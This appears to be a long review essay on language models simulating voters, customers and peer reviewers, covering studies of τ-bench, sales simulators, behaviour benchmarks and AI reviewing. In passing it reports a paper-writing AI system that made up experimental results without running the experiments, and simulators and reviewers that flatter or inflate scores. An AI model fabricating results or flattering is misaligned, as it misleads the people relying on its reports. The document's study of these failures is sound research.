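The first rule applies no matter how low the stakes are. Novelli and colleagues argue that simulated participants are too agreeable, drift away from their personas and leave out minority views, so they can't show how people negotiate a political opinion. They report no new test, and their direct evidence on simulated focus groups comes mainly from *Focus Agent*. The rule still seems sensible, because the later results on groups also show too much agreement.

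The rules for comparing messages can lead a campaign to drop a good message before any voter sees it. In the paper's example, an imaginary campaign tests three messages on simulated swing voters. Message A does best and message B comes second, but live groups respond most strongly to B, and the campaign adopts it. This works because B did well enough in the simulation to reach the live groups. If B had come last, the campaign might have dropped it, and no later test would have revealed the mistake. Prompted models often made such mistakes with the Upworthy headlines. A campaign can reduce this risk by including in its live groups a message that the simulation ranked low.

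Because simulations are cheap, a team can also easily keep running new ones until it gets the answer it prefers. Novelli and colleagues call this "results shopping" and recommend that the team commissioning a simulation not interpret its results. They would also ban some uses, such as simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, or working out how to discourage people from voting.

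Novelli and colleagues also worry that campaign staff will get out of practice over the longer term. A simulation takes hours and a round of focus groups takes weeks, so a campaign in a hurry will choose the simulation. After a few elections, its staff may be worse at telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm, or at noticing when a silence matters. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that similar worries, such as those about calculators and satellite navigation, are often overblown. They also accept that a party may have little to lose if it has never been able to afford focus groups.

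## Simulated customers in service and sales

The simulated people in the earlier tests mostly reacted to something fixed, such as a question, a headline or a product concept. A simulated customer has to hold a conversation, and what it says affects what the other side does next. Companies mainly use these user simulators to test AI agents, which are programs that can look things up and take actions as well as talk. A company can test a refund agent on thousands of simulated customers overnight without inconveniencing real ones.

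### 451 people take the customer's place

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each one, a language model plays a customer according to written instructions. For example, the customer may want to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one available, with the difference going to a gift card. The agent can't see the instructions. It has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's policies and make the right changes in a database. A program then checks the final state of the database, and the agent passes or fails.

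Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the customer's instructions to 451 people in the United States. All of them dealt with the same agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks.

The study compared the customers' behaviour on four measures, mostly by counting words and patterns in their messages. Communication style includes length and politeness. Information pattern covers how early a customer gives details, such as order numbers, and how many they give at once. Clarification covers the questions customers ask and their expressions of doubt or certainty. Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

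Each count gets a score of 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so it scores 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Its messages had three words or fewer 1.0% of the time, compared with 29.0% for people, which gives a score of 7. Each measure's score is the average of the scores for its counts.

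The User-Sim Index averages these four measures with two others. One is how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The other is how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings of the same conversations.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 44.1 |
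| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 67.1 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 48.9 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 61.7 |

The first column compares the groups of people with one another, so its scores are the practical ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator. About seven points of the 17-point gap between it and people come from communication style, which includes details such as how often a message contains a dash. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 points lower overall than DeepSeek but matched the agent's success rates slightly better. A company that only wants to know how often its agent will succeed therefore shouldn't choose a simulator by the index alone.

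More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, well above the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, compared with 59.2 for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's models were the exception, as newer ones tended to score higher.

### An easier customer and a kinder judge

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. With this many conversations, the 14-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

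One retail task, in which the customer wants to return an air purifier, suggests how the gap arises. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and took eight turns to finish the request. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed which item and order it meant, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. An agent that can't handle vague or incomplete messages will rarely show this weakness with a customer who writes so clearly.

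The gap between simulated and human customers may have widened since. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 82.4 to 84.4% of the time with three leading models as customers, against 63.6% with people. But that human figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with the older GPT-5.2 agent. If *MIMESIS* reused that result, part of the difference comes from the better agent, and only testing GPT-5.5 with people could show how much.

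Simulators also rated the service too highly. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so it was too positive about the experience but not the result. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, so that check can't replace the customer's opinion either.

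Asking the model to play a more difficult customer did not help in one small test. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and it showed no more emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and it matched the agent's real success rates less closely. The test tried only one prompt, so a better one might work.

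### Success depends on who the customer is

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested τ-bench with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To get tasks of varying difficulty, they ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. With American participants, the average success rate was 45.2%, only 4.8 points lower, but the average gap across the difficulty levels was 15.1 points.

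With American users, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of those it had completed three times out of five. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation makes hard tasks look harder than they are and moderate ones look easier.

The conclusion about hard tasks is weaker than it looks, because an agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some of the "0%" tasks probably scored zero by chance, and the agent might have completed them in another set of runs with the same simulator. The result for moderate tasks is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-4o's success rate over all the retail tasks was 67.8%, so tasks chosen for scoring 60% should, if anything, score slightly higher when repeated. They scored much lower with people, although each difficulty level had only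 three tasks.

Differences between speakers may matter more to a company. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white participants who mainly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black participants who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second rate comes from only 22 people. The simulated success rate of 50% was therefore close to the overall rate for the white participants, but about ten points too high for the Black participants. Because the researchers selected participants by race and dialect together, they can't fully separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

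Simulation can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, and judged who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the human ones. In most of the human conversations they blamed the customer, for reasons such as misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might never train it to detect a customer's confusion.

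The choice of simulator can change how good an agent appears. The same GPT-4o agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the customer. A company that updated its simulator and its agent at the same time could mistake such a rise for an improvement in the agent.

### Polite but quick to argue

Simulated customers are very polite, but Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that most simulated users push back more than people do. The study used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang selected replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had claimed, and compared the user's next message with one that a simulator wrote at the same point. Pushback meant doubting or rejecting what the assistant said, or insisting on the original claim.

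| Messages that push back | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude models answered only about 200 of the nearly 1,800 conversations, but people's rates in that subset were almost the same as in the full set. Only Haiku argued less than people. Sonnet and Opus argued far more than people, but they reacted to a challenge about as people do, with a clear rise in pushback. Luna did not react this way. A simulator can therefore predict a change correctly even when it gets the overall level wrong, as simulator A did with the charity's letters.

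Luna's pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. Luna disputed 21% of the assistant's challenges that another model judged correct, about the same as people (19%), but 49% of those judged incorrect, compared with 24% for people. Luna even argued against claims it was supposed to hold. One real user argued that nothing can ever fall into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong.

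The finding that challenges made no difference to Luna is less certain. Luna often answered a challenge by saying that the assistant had misunderstood the request, and some of these messages were pushback. Counting all of them as pushback makes Luna's reaction to a challenge about as large as people's, though it still argues too much whether or not it is challenged. Language models also assigned all the labels, and two of them agreed only moderately on which positions were correct.

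These users were chatting with a general assistant, so the results may not apply to customers requesting refunds. But if simulated customers check facts in the same way, they will catch more of an agent's mistakes than real customers do. In a test, the simulated customer would correct wrong information and give the agent a chance to recover, while a real customer might believe it.

### Customers who could decide not to buy

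The people in both τ-bench studies were playing assigned roles. Someone told to return an air purifier, for example, never decides that the return isn't worth the trouble. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, argues that such studies can't test whether simulators make decisions the way real customers do. The paper instead uses real sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, whose AI sales agent talks to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a verified payment.

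Chen took 374 of these conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers, and stopped each at up to three points (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages). At each point, Claude received the parent's profile and the real conversation so far, and wrote the parent's next message. The real and simulated customers reacted to the same history, so one odd simulated reply couldn't change the rest of the conversation, as it can when the whole conversation is simulated.

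A Claude model with a different prompt then assigned each of the two messages to one of five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The bias is the simulated stage minus the real one, averaged over each conversation and then over each group of customers. It is positive when the simulated customer seems more interested than the real one.

The simulator's bias was +0.40 for people who never bought and +0.09 for buyers. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated non-buyers. They were considering the purchase in 21.9% of their messages, compared with 40.1% for the simulated ones. In one case, a real parent wrote only "Busy", while the simulated parent asked "How much?"

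The result was almost the same when a DeepSeek model replaced Claude as the simulator, and when a DeepSeek model assigned the stages. Chen then told the simulator that real parents may be uninterested, impatient or evasive, and that it shouldn't feign interest. The bias fell to +0.10 for non-buyers, but for buyers it became −0.19, so the difference between the two groups hardly changed (0.30 before, 0.29 after). Chen infers that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other, because the simulator can't identify which parents should lose interest, and that prompting can't solve the problem.

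### What a perfect simulator would get wrong

This inference is flawed. Suppose two parents have the same profile and have had the same conversation so far. When the agent names the price, one parent writes "Busy" and never buys, while the other asks how to pay and then pays. If parents in this position split evenly between the two replies, a perfect simulator will give each reply half the time. Its replies will then average stage 2 for both parents, halfway between resisting (0) and deciding (4).

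| | Real reply | Real stage | Perfect simulator's average | Apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent who never buys | "Busy" | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Parent who buys | "How do I pay?" | 4 | 2 | −2 |

The simulator looks much too keen when it plays a customer who didn't buy and much too cool when it plays one who did, although nobody with the same information could do better. The flaw is in sorting the conversations by an outcome that hadn't happened yet when the simulator wrote its message. In the same way, a forecaster who correctly gives a 50% chance of rain every day will seem to have underestimated the chance on wet days and overestimated it on dry ones.

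Chen treats a difference of zero between the groups as the sign of a faithful simulator. But a perfect simulator would show a positive difference whenever the customer's next message contains a new clue to the outcome. This must happen often in sales, because customers know things about their money, mood and plans that they haven't yet told the agent.

The paper doesn't answer this objection. It tests whether seeing the rest of the conversation influences the model that assigns the stages, but this only checks for hindsight in the labels, not in the simulator. It also proves that certain errors cancel out when the two groups are compared, such as a simulator being too keen by the same amount in both. The hindsight effect doesn't cancel, because it has opposite signs in the two groups. The paper comes closest to an answer when it remarks that the simulator has seen the same conversation as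 the customer, so "what it lacks is not information but a behavioral mode". But the simulator does lack information, because it doesn't know what the customer hasn't said.

### What survives

A fair test averages errors over all customers, because a perfect simulator's errors on buyers and non-buyers would then cancel out. The sample contained about as many buyers as non-buyers, so the average should weight the two groups by their real numbers, 793 buyers and 1,997 non-buyers.

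| | Non-buyers | Buyers | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with a profile only | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| Simulator told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.02 |
| Perfect simulator | above 0 | below 0 | 0 |

The plain simulator fails this test. Its bias is +0.31, and it made even buyers seem too interested, when a perfect simulator should make them seem less interested than they were. Under the same weighting, about 23% of real messages and 14% of simulated ones are classed as resistance, while 25% of real messages and 42% of simulated ones are classed as considering. Simulated customers were therefore too interested, although the split by outcome exaggerates how far the error is confined to non-buyers.

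The instruction, which Chen counts as a failure, may have worked rather well. Its weighted bias is close to zero, and the biases for the two groups have the signs a perfect simulator would show. With only 200 conversations, the true average could easily be a tenth of a stage higher or lower. An average of zero also doesn't prove that the simulated customers lose interest at the right moments, because resisting at random could produce the same average. To find out, Chen could group conversations by how promising they looked at the time and check whether real and simulated replies match within each group.

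The objection also applies to the finding that the problem grows as a conversation goes on. The difference between non-buyers and buyers rises from 0.05 at the first point to 0.15 at the second and 0.71 at the last. Chen interprets this as a failure to lose interest that accumulates over the conversation. But the difference could also grow with a perfect simulator, because the last point comes just before buyers pay, when their next message is most likely to reveal the outcome. The weighted bias doesn't rise in the same way. It is about 0.24, 0.39 and 0.30 at the same three points.

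After the agent made a sales pitch, 45% of real customers' replies showed them considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated customers' replies. After a neutral question, the shares were almost the same (3.5% and 4.7%). This is one of the paper's most useful results, and it doesn't depend on the outcome. Hindsight can't explain the gap after a pitch, because the simulator knew that the agent had just made one. The large share of buyers in the sample can't explain it either, because it makes the real replies more interested than those of typical customers.

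However, the title claims more than the study tested. Chen compared messages only at points where the real customer replied, and the simulator had to write something each time, so the comparison included no case of either one leaving the conversation. Huang let the simulators choose not to reply, but they rarely did. That is more direct evidence that simulated people stay too long, though it comes from ordinary chatbot conversations.

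### Likes, purchases and complaints

Records of online behavior avoid the hindsight problem if we compare overall rates. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a benchmark built from three months of logs from 200 users of Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform. The logs contain 2.12 million interactions. A model receives a user's profile, history and current situation, such as a video or a product page, and predicts whether the user will take actions such as liking, commenting or buying.

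People mostly do none of these things. The rate of positive actions in the real data was below 10%, and all the models predicted substantially higher rates. OmniBehavior's project page says that models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated users' actions by 40–60%, but doesn't specify whether this means per cent or percentage points. If the real rate were 8%, a 50% overestimate would give 12%, while a 50-point overestimate would give 58%.

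The ambiguity matters because people seem to overpredict too. Three annotators did a sample of the tasks with the same information. In video browsing, about 9% of the possible actions happened. The annotators predicted 64% of those, and 43% of their predictions were correct, which implies that they predicted about 13% of the possible actions, roughly one and a half times as many as happened. The models overpredicted about as badly as the annotators if their excess is in per cent, but far worse if it is in percentage points.

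Either way, it is surprising that the models overestimated how often these actions happen. When an action happens less than 10% of the time, a model that always gave the likelier answer would nearly always predict "no", so its predicted rate would be too low. Choosing the likeliest answer can have a similar effect in opinion polls, where it makes a majority look unanimous.

The models also made users too similar to one another. In the real data, the variation in one user's behaviour over time was 0.29 times the variation between users. In the simulations, the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so two simulated users often differed little more than one simulated user did on two occasions. Other simulated audiences show the same compression in their answers.

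In customer-service chats, real users often expressed strong negative feelings, while the models' messages were mostly neutral or positive. Real complaints were full of words such as "refund", "fake" and "broken", while simulated complaints were full of phrases such as "could you" and "may I ask". The models can sound angry when the conversation is already angry, so they may be better at continuing a quarrel than at starting one. In one example, a customer had been waiting weeks for an electric comb and had threatened to have the seller fined. Most of the models continued with complaints or threats, some harsher than the customer's actual next message.

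### What an agent learns from customers who stay

Companies also train agents on simulated customers. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward, so it learns whatever works with the customers used in training.

Suppose a sales agent earns a reward whenever the customer's next message shows them considering the purchase, and a gentler approach than a pitch achieves this 60% of the time with both real and simulated customers. If a pitch achieves it 45% of the time with the matchmaking service's real customers but 75% of the time with simulated ones, an agent trained on the simulated customers learns to pitch, even though the gentler approach works better on real ones. A real customer who feels pressured may also leave and never come back, but an agent whose simulated customers always reply has no reason to learn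 when to stop.

Chen did not train an agent, so this is a prediction. The best evidence that training on unrealistic users does not transfer to people comes from general assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing model learned to earn higher rewards from its simulator, but people preferred it to the untrained original only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred a copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages 58% of the time.

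In an automated test on real users' requests, the difference between these two trained copies was largest for creative writing and other open-ended tasks. In mathematics and programming, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Unrealistic training might therefore do little harm to an agent that looks up the status of an order. It would probably do more harm to a sales agent, whose success depends on how the customer reacts.

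A larger role-playing model did not produce a better assistant, which fits the finding on τ-bench that more capable models aren't reliably better simulators. Phan and colleagues also report that agents trained with their purpose-built simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine simulated users not used in training either group. This held for all nine, but they were also language models, and some may share the traits that make simulated customers easy to serve.

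None of these studies trained a sales agent on simulated customers and then tried it on real ones. The matchmaking service could run this test by randomly assigning new customers to its current agent or to one retrained on simulated customers. It would need to count payments, complaints and customers who stop replying, because a pushier agent might make a few more sales this month but drive away people who would have bought later.

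## Reviewers of scientific papers

A researcher about to submit a paper can ask a chatbot to review the draft as an audience of experts would. The researcher may want a list of problems to fix before anyone else sees them, or a forecast of what the real reviewers will think. A machine review can be good at finding problems but useless for predicting the reviewers' opinions.

Most of the evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, because some of them publish their reviews. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), several researchers score each submission on a scale up to 10. A senior researcher called an area chair then weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Most accepted papers are presented as posters, and a few as talks.

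### How far human reviewers agree

A forecast of the reviewers' verdict can be no more reliable than the verdict itself. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, has tested its own consistency by sending some submissions to two separate committees. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one such experiment, the second committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers the first accepted. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which up to 23% of decisions depended on who reviewed the paper.

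These two figures are closer than they look, because the first is a share of accepted papers and the second is a share of all papers. Suppose two committees each accept 25 of the same 100 papers and disagree about 24. Each then accepts 12 papers that the other rejects, or 48% of the papers it accepts.

Reviewers also notice different things. Loc and colleagues pooled the flaws that human and machine reviewers had found in 600 papers, and had a language model check each flaw against the paper. Of the flaws that people found, 84% were each raised by only one reviewer. The check upheld 94% of these, compared with 96% of the flaws that several reviewers had raised, so most of the flaws raised by only one person were probably real. If a machine review misses something that a human reviewer complains about, another human might well have missed it too.

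*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) gives a rough upper limit on how well a single review can predict whether a paper is accepted. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, a human reviewer's score fell on the same side of the acceptance line as the final decision 78% of the time. That figure is inflated because the reviewers' scores helped determine the decision.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

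Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, review 1,441 papers submitted to ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. Its average score was 6.86, compared with 5.70 for human reviewers, and it raised the scores of weak papers most. On average, it scored ICLR papers 2.5 points higher than human reviewers did when they had given about 3.5, and 0.3 points lower when they had given 7.5.

Sorting the papers by their human scores exaggerates this pattern. Some papers with very low scores had harsh reviewers, so a new human reviewer would also have scored them higher on average. But that can't explain why the overall average score was more than a point too high. Memorization of the reviews, which had been public for years, can't easily explain it either, because a model that had memorized them should have been more accurate.

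In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported even stronger compression in GPT-4o, an older model they chose because GPT-5's training data probably included the real reviews. GPT-4o gave nearly every ICLR 2025 paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. Researchers who seemed to have used a model to help write their reviews were much less lenient than GPT-4o. They scored weak papers about half a point higher than other reviewers did, and better papers almost the same. They may have corrected the model's judgement, or used the model only to write up their own.

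By August 2026, stronger models were doing better. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) tested three of them on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions: 100 rejected papers, 100 posters and 100 talks on similar topics. The models' training data ended before the submission period.

| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
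| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models separated accepted papers from rejected ones, but none separated posters from talks. None gave a 0 or a 10, though some human reviewers did. Gemini was the most lenient and gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. A 6 from Gemini meant about the same as a 4 from Claude.

The comparison between posters and talks gives the human reviewers an advantage. The conference chose the talks partly by their human scores, so those scores were bound to separate the two groups to some extent. The human score was also an average over several reviewers, which can take values such as 5.3, while each model gave one score and could choose only even numbers.

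Weaker models still failed to tell good papers from bad ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that when two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, read only the text, their average scores for clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances were all between 7.0 and 7.2. Human reviewers gave these groups average scores of 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' scores with human reviewers' scores for 50 ICLR 2026 papers. The models were given the versions that the reviewers had read, before any revisions. The reviewers' average score was 4.3, GPT-5's was 6.8, and Llama 4 and Qwen3 both averaged 7.9. GPT-5 still ranked the papers moderately well, as its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the reviewers' scores. The correlations for Llama 4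 and Qwen3 were close to zero.

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, October 2026) covers 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 on its measure of agreement with human scores, above the human reviewers' own 0.835. The comparison favors the model, because one reviewer's score contains that person's quirks, and a cautious model can be closer to the average than another human would be. It is more useful for an author to know that, given one accepted and one rejected paper at random, Sonnet would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

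Not all current models have a positivity bias when they review papers. GPT-5.5's scores averaged 3.6 in this study, which is probably lower than people would score the papers. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used the same model in a more elaborate simulation, with several reviewers and a chance for the author to reply. The model's scores averaged 5.4 on 100 human-written papers, the same as the real reviewers' average. The two studies used different papers and instructions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but neither suggests that GPT-5.5 overrates papers.

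How well automated reviewers match people also depends on the conference. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), the correlation between one automated reviewer and people was 0.33 at one conference and 0.54 at another. For a different system, the correlation fell from 0.36 to about zero.

Language models may agree with human reviewers partly because some reviewers use language models to write their reviews. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial machine writing in 27% of the reviews at the latest ICLR they studied.

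### Asking for a harsher review

An author who knows that a model is lenient might tell it to be strict. Zhu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini:

| Score | No special instruction | Told to be a tough evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 5 | 2% | 13% |
| 6 | 31% | 73% |
| 8 | 66% | 7% |

The average score falls from about 7.3 to 5.8, close to people's scores. But nearly three-quarters of the papers now get a 6, so an author learns little from getting a 6. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) found a similar trade-off on 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. Telling the model to score lower and showing it past scores brought its average closest to people's but made its ranking of the papers worse. Giving it the conference's guidance for area chairs also reduced the error, with little change in the ranking.

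A model's leniency also depends on its task. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it for the final decision, it accepted only 44, all of them among the 107 that the conference had accepted. GPT-4o hardly criticised papers when it reviewed them itself, but it was stricter than the area chairs when it had other people's criticism to read. This suggests that its high scores came partly from failing to find or weigh the problems, and not only from sycophancy.

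### Confident prose and model-written papers

The scores that language models give papers depend partly on things unrelated to the research, such as how confident the writing sounds. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in a more confident style and a more cautious one, and told it not to change the content. Six models reviewed both versions, and all favoured the confident one. Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and lower for 6%. It would have accepted only the confident version for 21% of the papers and only the cautious version for 3%. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 6% and 1%. Changing how much a paper sounded like the work of a native English speaker made little difference.

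All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and one open model clearly scored the confident versions above the originals. These results don't show that authors can gain much by boasting. The cautious versions were also far more hesitant than a normal paper, with about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Human reviewers may react to hedging too, but this study didn't test them.

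Models also tend to favour papers that models wrote. Li and colleagues had a system of DeepSeek models write a paper on the same topic as each of the 100 human-written papers. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave the model-written papers higher average scores, by 0.33, 0.17 and 0.14 points. The writing system made up its results by predicting what its experiments would show instead of running them, and the researchers capped the improvements at those in the matching human paper.

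Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science then compared 15 of the pairs without knowing who had written what. They made only 30 judgements, preferring the human paper in 57% of them and the model's in 33%. The researchers had also picked the pairs in which the reviewing models' scores most favoured the model-written paper, which is where those scores were most likely to be wrong. The result is decent evidence that the reviewing models made mistakes in these cases, but weak evidence about model-written papers in general.

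Sharma and colleagues had a simpler explanation for a similar pattern at real conferences. Model-assisted reviews seemed especially lenient towards model-assisted papers, but those papers were more often weak, and assisted reviews are more lenient towards weak papers whether or not a model helped write them. The apparent favouritism disappeared among accepted papers. Compressing scores in this way can narrow the gap between weak and better papers, but it can't explain why weak papers would score higher. If the model-written papers in *LLM-REVal* were weaker, something else must have raised their scores. Writing style is a plausible cause, since human papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when a model polished 40% of their text.

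The same study found that language models scored papers about the failures and risks of AI systems 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than papers proposing new methods, even though people had given both kinds the same scores. A machine review of a paper about AI failures or risks is therefore likely to be too harsh.

### Problems that a machine review finds

The text of a machine review is often more useful than its score. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 words per ICLR paper and typically raised 36 points, while human reviewers wrote about 450 words and raised 11. GPT-5 mentioned 52% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had found between them, while a single human reviewer mentioned 27% of those the others had found. When the researchers compared equal numbers of points, GPT-5 did about as well as a person, so its advantage came from raising more points, all of which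 the author has to read.

GPT-5 covered 46% of the concerns classed as essential but 12% of the minor ones. Its emphasis may still differ from that of human reviewers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that criticisms from models were more often about missing comparisons with other methods, while those from people were more often about computing costs.

Matching human complaints is an imperfect test, because a machine may find a real flaw that no human noticed. Loc and colleagues therefore counted any flaw that passed the check against the paper. The best of five specialised review systems, Reviewer2, found 64% of the critical flaws in the pool, compared with 31% for human reviews. The other four found between 20% and 35%. However, each system's valid flaws went into the pool, so the more a system listed, the more it was scored against its own findings. The share of invalid flaws ranged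 from about 4% for Reviewer2 to 16% for another system, CycleReviewer, and the true rates are probably higher because the check rarely rejected vague criticism.

*PRISM* also concludes that machines apply much the same standard to every paper regardless of merit, because only the human reviews differed clearly between accepted and rejected papers. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the comparison measured the quality of the reviews, such as the share of a paper's critical flaws that each one found, rather than the scores that reviewers gave. People found a larger share in rejected papers, by about five percentage points, while machines found similar shares in both. But a reviewer who always finds 30% of the flaws will list six in a paper with twenty and three in a paper with ten, and can still tell which paper is worse. The difference in the human reviews may also arise because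 papers are more likely to be rejected when reviewers find their critical flaws.

### The AAAI and ICML programmes

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which took place at AAAI-26, a general AI conference. All 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The system checked each paper in several stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft before finishing. It cost less than a dollar per paper. Its reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so the trial provides no evidence about forecasting.

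Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. They rated their agreement with nine statements from −2 to 2, and the AI reviews were rated better on six of them. The table shows the main differences.

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not previously considered | +0.61 |
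| Suggests improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |
| Contains technical errors itself | AI worse by 0.22 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |

Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. In written comments, respondents most often complained that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Among committee members, 47% said the AI had found something a human would have had trouble catching, and 49% said it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

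The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which review came from the AI. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. They had reason to favor the AI review because, unlike a human review, it had no score that could get their paper rejected.

Planted errors allow a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Biswas and colleagues inserted 783 errors into published papers, one at a time. The full system found 64% of them, and a model given a single prompt asking for a review found 43%. For errors concerning a paper's significance, they found 45% and 26%. An author who pastes a draft into a chatbot is using something closer to the single prompt. Newer models may find more, but a review that reports no serious errors is weak evidence that there are none.

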